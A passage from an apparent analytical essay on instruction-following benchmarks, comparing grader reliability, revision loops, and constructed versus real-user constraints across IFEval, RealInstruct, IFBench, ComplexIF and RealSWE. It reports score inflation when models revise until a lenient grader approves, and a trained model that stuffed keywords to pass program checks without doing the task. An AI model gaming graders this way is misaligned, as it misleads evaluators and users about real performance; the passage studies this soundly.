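where $\varepsilon$ is the allowance for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.1 when the model would replace crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. The allowance is largest for experts because their time costs the most.

No model passed on MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, even with the allowance of 0.2, and the models that failed include a widely used grader. Passing is also harder when annotators disagree, because it is unclear whom the model should match. The kappa between EvalJudge's two pools was only 0.44, so a failure there could be due to the annotators as much as the grader.

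A grader can pass the standard test and still give the wrong failure rate. Suppose people find that a strong model violates 5% of its constraints. A grader that marks every constraint as satisfied would do worse than a careful annotator on only about 5% of them, which is within the test's allowance of 0.1 for crowd workers. With enough examples, it could pass the test without finding a violation. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version of the test for unbalanced labels, and constraint benchmarks should use it.

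The original test was designed for data in which the same people label every example. Crowdsourced data rarely meets this condition, and each "annotator" in EvalJudge is a pool of workers. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws several human labels for each example, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether agreement within the group falls. About 100 examples are often enough, and models passed in about half of the real-world set-ups. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task, so passing on one kind of annotation is weak evidence that it would pass on another.

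### Revising answers until the grader approves

Grader errors matter even more when a model revises its answers in response to the verdicts. The revision experiments described earlier used Ferraz and colleagues' DeCRIM method (Decompose, Critique and Refine). A critic, which can be a model or a program, checks the answer for violations. The model revises its answer up to ten times, stopping once the critic approves it.

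With GPT-4-Turbo as both critic and scorer, the share of requests that Mistral 7B fully satisfied rose from 76.8% to 93.7%, well above GPT-4's 78.8%. Ferraz and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic and treat it as an upper bound.

After revision, the grader marked 95.2% of Mistral's constraints as satisfied. That score is too high to take literally, because a grader that wrongly marks 6.6% of satisfied constraints as violated would give even a faultless model only 93.4%. Either the grader's false-alarm rate is much lower on revised answers, or the revision process selected answers that this grader happened to pass.

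Repeated grading can raise a score without improving the answers. The grader approves an answer with one violation about 31% of the time. If a model rewrote such an answer ten times without fixing the violation, and the grader's errors were independent, the probability that at least one version passed would be $1 - 0.69^{10}$, or about 98%. The real effect must be much smaller, because a grader tends to repeat its mistakes on similar answers. Revision also removes false alarms. Based on EvalJudge's error rates, about half of the violations that GPT-4-Turbo reported in Mistral's first answers involved constraints that Mistral had already satisfied.

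Programs score IFEval, so its results help separate real improvement from these effects. The table gives the percentage of fully satisfied requests before and after revision.

| | RealInstruct, GPT-4-Turbo as critic and scorer | IFEval, programs as critic and scorer | IFEval, GPT-4 as critic, programs as scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 76.8 → 93.7 | 60.1 → 80.4 | 60.1 → 68.2 |
| Zephyr 7B | 69.5 → 91.1 | 53.6 → 74.5 | – |
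| Vicuna 7B | 57.6 → 91.7 | 36.0 → 47.0 | – |

Mistral's 20-point gain with programs as critics is mostly real, because the programs make few mistakes for a model to exploit. This gain shows that a small model can often fix a violation once it is told which constraint it broke. The last column best shows what a model critic achieves, because the critic and the scorer are different. The gain there was 8 points, less than half the gain from the programs' accurate feedback.

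Vicuna's results look more suspicious. It gained 34 points when GPT-4-Turbo scored its revisions and only 11 on IFEval, where programs did the scoring. IFEval's harder constraints may explain some of the gap, but Vicuna, as the weakest model, would also benefit most from a grader that eventually passes bad answers.

Ferraz and colleagues also used a separate model, Prometheus 2, to compare the overall quality of Mistral's original and revised answers. On RealInstruct, it rated the revised answer better in 33% of cases and the original better in 22%. This suggests that revision improved the answers somewhat, or at least did little harm, but the comparison doesn't measure how many constraints the answers satisfied.

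People could measure how much of the 17-point gain is real by labeling Mistral's original and revised answers to 100 randomly chosen requests, without knowing which were which. They would label about 700 constraints, which would cost a little over $200 for one pool of annotators at EvalJudge's rates.

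## Whether constructed benchmarks understate failures

People who argue for testing on logged requests often claim both that the constraints researchers invent differ from those users set and that invented constraints make models look better than they are. There is good evidence for the first claim, but whether the second is true depends on the benchmark and the year. The two teams that built benchmarks from real requests expected opposite effects. Ferraz and colleagues call synthetic constraints "sometimes artificially difficult", which would make a constructed benchmark overstate failures. Lior and colleagues suspect that benchmarks assembled from a list of constraints may lean towards basic ones, which would understate failures.

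### How invented constraints differ from real ones

Only 6.3% of RealInstruct's 1,055 constraints belong to one of IFEval's 25 types, and 11 of those types never occur in RealInstruct. Word limits (28 constraints) and the language of the answer (18) probably make up most of the overlap. Users more often ask for the answer to cover certain content, such as points about water safety, whereas IFEval's constraints can only require particular words. Another 68 constraints apply to every item in an answer, such as three recommended dishes for each restaurant, and 62 concern tone or writing style.

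The 6.3% applies only to IFEval. Other constructed benchmarks, such as InFoBench and FollowBench, also include constraints on content and style. Ferraz and colleagues based their categories mainly on existing benchmarks, so many real constraints must have fitted those categories. Still, they classed 28.8% of the constraints as "Others", including a request to divide a story into parts to maintain suspense.

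Real requests also combine constraints differently from constructed ones. Lior and colleagues measured which types of constraint occur together in WildIFEval and found that few pairs appear more often than chance would predict. Users combine a role with a style slightly more often than expected, but those who set a format seldom also set a style or a role. A benchmark that draws constraints at random will pair format with style or role more often than users do.

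IFBench is even further from ordinary use. Pyatkin and colleagues asked people which constraints they had tried on models, and wrote others to test basic skills such as counting. One constraint requires two statements for every question, and another requires the answer to use every punctuation mark, including the interrobang (?!). The researchers concede that their constraints "might sometimes seem unnatural or contrived".

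None of this settles whether constraints from real users are harder than constructed ones. A request for exactly 300 words is equally difficult whether a user or a researcher wrote it.

### The same models on IFEval and RealInstruct

Ferraz and colleagues report scores on both benchmarks for four models. All figures are percentages, and those for Zephyr and Vicuna come from runs with a reminder to follow the constraints.

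| | Requests fully satisfied, IFEval | Requests fully satisfied, RealInstruct | Constraints satisfied, IFEval | Constraints satisfied, RealInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.3 | 78.8 | 85.4 | 91.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 75.2 | 66.3 | 87.8 |
| Zephyr 7B | 53.6 | 69.5 | 62.0 | 84.7 |
| Vicuna 7B | 36.0 | 57.6 | 46.1 | 77.4 |

GPT-4 fully satisfied about the same share of requests on RealInstruct and IFEval, but the three smaller models did 15 to 22 points worse on IFEval. Someone judging by IFEval alone in 2024 would have expected those three models to fail real users more often than RealInstruct suggests.

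The GPT-4 comparison is the least reliable of the four. GPT-4's IFEval scores come from the original 2023 paper and may be for a different version of the model. They are also the loose scores; the strict score for whole requests was 76.9%.

GPT-4's request scores are similar on the two benchmarks, even though IFEval has 1.4 constraints per request and RealInstruct has 3.5. GPT-4 violated 14.6% of IFEval's constraints and 8.1% of RealInstruct's. If IFEval's requests had 3.5 constraints each, all as hard as the current ones and independent of one another, GPT-4 would have fully satisfied about 58% of the requests.

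A lenient grader almost certainly does not explain why the real constraints look easier for Mistral. GPT-4-Turbo marked 12.2% of Mistral's real constraints as violated, while programs marked 33.7% of its IFEval constraints as violated. For the true rates to be equal, GPT-4-Turbo would have to have missed 64% of Mistral's violations on the real constraints, even if it raised no false alarms. Its estimated miss rate on EvalJudge was 37%, and it did raise false alarms. For GPT-4, the required miss rate is 45%, again assuming no false alarms. That is more plausible, especially if the grader favored its own model family.

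### IFEval after 2024

IFEval no longer looks artificially difficult. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured IFEval scores of 95.9% for GPT-5 and 92.1% for Llama 3.3 70B. According to Pyatkin and colleagues, even some models with 2 billion parameters score above 80%.

Llama 3.3 70B's results are the strongest numerical evidence that constructed benchmarks understate failures. The model failed 8% of IFEval's requests but between 25% and 30% of WildIFEval's tasks, a failure rate at least three times as high.

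Most of that gap may come from the number of constraints per request and from grading errors, though, rather than from who wrote the constraints. A score of 92.1% with 1.4 constraints per request implies that the model meets about 94.3% of them individually, if its failures are independent. With WildIFEval's 3.25 constraints per task, it would then fully satisfy 83% of tasks. A grader that wrongly fails 5% of satisfied constraints and misses 40% of violations, roughly Gemini 3 Pro's estimated error rates on *IF-RewardBench*, would lower the apparent score to 76%. That is just above the range that Lior and colleagues report, and their grader probably had higher error rates because it judged answers without reasoning first.

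A high IFEval score can also mislead because training can raise it while making a model's answers worse in general. Pyatkin and colleagues further trained a version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, rewarding it whenever a program confirmed that an answer met the request's constraints. The training data used IFEval's 25 types of constraint and 29 new ones. The model's IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2%, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. GPT-4.1 also preferred the original model's answers when it judged both models' answers against the requests without the added constraints.

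A benchmark graded by a program can understate the failures that a user would notice. In one printed example, the prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and adds that the answer must contain certain keywords, highlight at least six sections and reach 972 words. The trained model repeated the keywords over and over and never worked on the problem. A program that checks only keywords, highlights and length can pass such an answer. RealInstruct's grader should catch it, because it must mark every constraint as failed if the answer doesn't perform the main task.

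Some of the gain from training is also specific to what the model practised. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on, for example, limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested it on limits of 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower than a model trained on the same range as the test.

### Newer tests are hard again

IFBench adds one or two of its 58 constraint types to unreleased requests from WildChat. People checked that each constraint suited its request, and programs check the answers. In mid-2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. The Tülu model that had scored 81.1% on IFEval before the extra training scored 25.5% on IFBench. Both benchmarks use invented constraints and program checks, so replacing one set of invented constraints with another was enough to lower the score by more than 55 points, far more than any gap between IFEval and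 the real-request benchmarks.

Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the low scores to overfitting to IFEval's constraint types. But they also deliberately chose challenging constraints, so the scores could reflect difficulty as well as unfamiliarity. Their training experiment partly separates the two. After training on constraints that included none of IFBench's, the Tülu model scored 44.6% on IFBench. Practice on related skills clearly helped, but the score was still less than half the model's 92.2% on IFEval. I think much of the remaining gap comes from harder constraints.

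A test can be hard without using odd constraints that a program can check. For *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote 1,645 prompts, each with a checklist of up to 20 criteria. The model o3-mini grades each criterion separately, and an answer passes only if it meets them all. In November 2025, GPT-5 averaged 77.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 74.7% across the benchmark's three parts: single requests, conversations in which earlier instructions still apply, and conversations with standing instructions in a system prompt (text that a developer gives a model before the user's first message).

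On the 402 single requests, which average 7.4 criteria each, GPT-5 scored 86.9%. If its misses were independent, it must have met each criterion roughly 98% of the time. At that rate, it would miss something in only about 6% of requests with 3.5 constraints. The rate for real users could differ. The writers kept only prompts on which a model had failed, which makes the test harder than ordinary requests from the same experts and lowers the score, while a lenient grader would raise it. But the calculation does show that a model can rarely miss a given criterion and still get a score that sounds poor.

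ComplexIF supports the same point within a single benchmark. One half puts one to three of IFBench's constraints into conversations of 4 to 10 user turns and uses programs to check the final answer. The other half uses criteria modelled on AdvancedIF's, such as keeping a persona or staying within a scope, and mostly uses models as graders. Xu and colleagues tested 14 models on both halves.

| | Program-checked half | Criteria half |
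|---|---|---|
| Constraints or criteria satisfied, average model | 37.5% | 90.6% |
| Tasks fully satisfied, best model | 48.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 76.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Constraints or criteria per task | 1 to 3 | 6.8 on average |

Researchers and models invented the constraints in both halves, yet the tested models met one kind more than twice as often as the other. The kind of constraint therefore seems to matter more than whether it came from a user. The 90.6% is close to GPT-4's 91.9% on RealInstruct, where most constraints also concern content or style. The models and graders differ, so the similarity may be partly a coincidence.

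Models also passed fewer tasks as the number of constraints rose. On the program-checked half, the average model passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. With three constraints, most models kept about a third of their single-constraint pass rate, and the two Gemini models kept about half. On the other half, pass rates fell from 75.7% for tasks with one to three criteria to 28.3% for those with 15 to 20.

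*EIFBENCH* is at the high end, averaging 74 constraints per item, spread over about eight tasks. It doesn't score whole items, but if it did, a model that independently met each constraint with probability 0.99 would fail more than half of them. ComplexConstraints, a 2026 benchmark by Mehta and colleagues, has 10 to 40 expert-written criteria per prompt, as Goldstein and colleagues note in their LIFT paper. Benchmark designers can produce almost any failure rate by choosing the number of constraints.

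### What differs besides the source of the constraints

A fair comparison would vary only whether a user or a researcher wrote the constraints. The next table shows what else differs between the published benchmarks.

| | Constraints per request | Checked by | What the selection favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 1.4 | Programs | Constraints that code can check |
| IFBench | 1 or 2 | Programs | Hard constraints that code can check |
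| AdvancedIF, single requests | 7.4 | o3-mini | Prompts that made a model fail |
| ComplexIF, program-checked half | 1 to 3 | Programs | Tasks that a strong model solved |
| RealInstruct | 3.5 | GPT-4-Turbo | Self-contained requests with explicit conditions |
| WildIFEval | 3.25 | DeepSeek-V3 | The 10% most clearly constrained requests |

AdvancedIF discards the prompts that its writers' model handled well, which tends to raise failure rates. ComplexIF tends to lower them by discarding tasks that a strong model couldn't solve. This removes impossible combinations of constraints, but also some that are only very hard. ComplexIF may also favor particular models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the criteria half of the benchmark, solved every task that stayed in that half and was one of its three graders. It also came first.

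Changing the grader can change a score by more than some of the differences discussed here. When Xu and colleagues had three models grade the same answers, the tested models' scores varied by 5 to 9 points depending on the grader. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient grader for 12 of the 14 models, and GPT-5.5 was the strictest for 13. A five-point gap between a constructed benchmark and a real one, each with its own grader, is therefore weak evidence that the constructed benchmark understates failures.

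### Similar rankings

Lior and colleagues report that WildIFEval and IFEval rank models similarly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.9. If the comparison covered all 14 of their models, the two rankings differ on the order of only about 5 of the 91 pairs. This seems to suggest that collecting real requests was unnecessary.

The other correlations in the same analysis weaken that conclusion.

| Compared with WildIFEval | What it tests | Kendall's tau |
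|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 0.96 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 0.93 |
| IFEval | Constraints that code can check | 0.90 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 0.87 |
| ARC-C | School science questions | 0.82 |

WildIFEval scores correlate slightly more strongly with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, than with scores on IFEval, another test of instruction following. The models differ so much in size that the large ones would score highest on almost any sensible test. Lior and colleagues also took the other benchmarks' scores from model cards and papers, where the test conditions may differ, so the small differences between these correlations mean little. A more informative check would compare only models of similar ability.

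Two benchmarks can rank models in the same order and still give different failure rates, since subtracting 20 points from every model's score would leave the order unchanged. Ferraz and colleagues ran four models on both IFEval and RealInstruct. The models finished in the same order each time, but GPT-4 led Mistral by 19 points on IFEval and by less than 4 on RealInstruct. Xu and colleagues found that seven open models ranked much the same on ComplexIF and IFBench (a Spearman correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match), though each scored only about half as high on ComplexIF.

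The ranking evidence suggests that constructed benchmarks such as IFEval are probably reliable for choosing between a very strong model and a very weak one. They are riskier for choosing between models of similar ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came sixth on the program-checked half of ComplexIF and third on the other half, so a buyer who cares about tone could pick the wrong model by relying on a test of formatting.

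### Rewording the same request

Controlled experiments avoid most of the confounds by changing one thing about a request and keeping the rest. Dong and colleagues did this for IFEval. Their benchmark, IFEval++, gives each of the 541 prompts nine variants, written by a model:

- Three reword the prompt and keep its constraints.
- Three add an extra constraint, which the scoring ignores.
- Three change a constraint's value or the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words".

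GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4%, a relative drop of 18.3%. The weakest model, Qwen3 0.6B, lost 61.8% of its score. These drops may not prove that models do much worse when a prompt departs from the familiar wording.

However, IFEval++ changed the scoring as well as the prompts, giving a model credit only if it passes all ten versions. If GPT-5 passed each version with probability 0.959, independently of the others, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. It actually did so 78.4% of the time, so the drop doesn't by itself show that the variants are harder than the originals.

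In the same paper, GPT-5 passed both the original and one reworded version of 93.3% of the prompts, so its accuracy on the reworded version was at least 93.3%. It was at most 97.4%, which GPT-5 would have reached by also passing the reworded version of every prompt it had originally failed. A single rewording therefore lowered GPT-5's accuracy by at most 2.6 points and may not have lowered it at all.

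Adding constraints seems to lower performance more than rewording does. GPT-5 passed the original and all three reworded versions of 90.4% of prompts, but only 86.5% when the three variants each added a constraint. This fits the pattern in ComplexIF, although here the added constraint didn't count towards the score. It could still distract the model from the original constraints.

IFEval++ is better evidence that scores depend on small details of the prompt. In a pilot experiment with Qwen3 8B, Dong and colleagues changed only the word limit in 48 prompts. Changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" was enough to make many of the answers fail. Rankings also changed between the two benchmarks. Gemma 3 27B was 17th among the open models on IFEval and 7th on IFEval++. But a model wrote the variants in the style of a test, so the results don't show what happens when ordinary users write the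 prompts.

### Realistic requests for coding

*RealSWE* comes closest to testing this directly, but it covers programming, which the two main real-request benchmarks leave out. It compares 718 logged requests to coding assistants with the problem descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks made from software projects' issue reports. In 88% of the logged requests, the user stated only the problem, sometimes with a little context such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions were that sparse. Users also wrote casually, while the descriptions were mostly formal.

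The researchers then rewrote 381 of the benchmark tasks to match the logged requests in content and style, without changing the software to be fixed or the reference solution. All seven models did worse on the realistic versions, by between 4.0 and 8.0 percentage points. The average drop was 6.4 points, from about 47% of tasks solved to about 40%. The drop was larger for bug fixes (9 points on average) than for requests for new features (4 points).

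This is the clearest case of a constructed benchmark understating failures, and the experiment showed that missing information was the cause. Casual wording had only small effects, which differed from model to model. Telling a model what the software should do instead of what it was doing raised its success on bug fixes by about 8 points, and giving the reason for a new feature added up to 7 points. Steps to reproduce a bug and details of the user's computer made no measurable difference.

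The result doesn't apply directly to constraint benchmarks. In *RealSWE*, models fail because users leave out something the tests check. RealInstruct and WildIFEval grade answers only against what the user wrote, and their filters are meant to remove requests that need more context. A user who wants a short email but doesn't mention length may be disappointed by a long one, and neither benchmark would count that as a failure. Benchmarks like these may therefore understate users' disappointment, as SWE-bench does, because they too start from unusually explicit requests.
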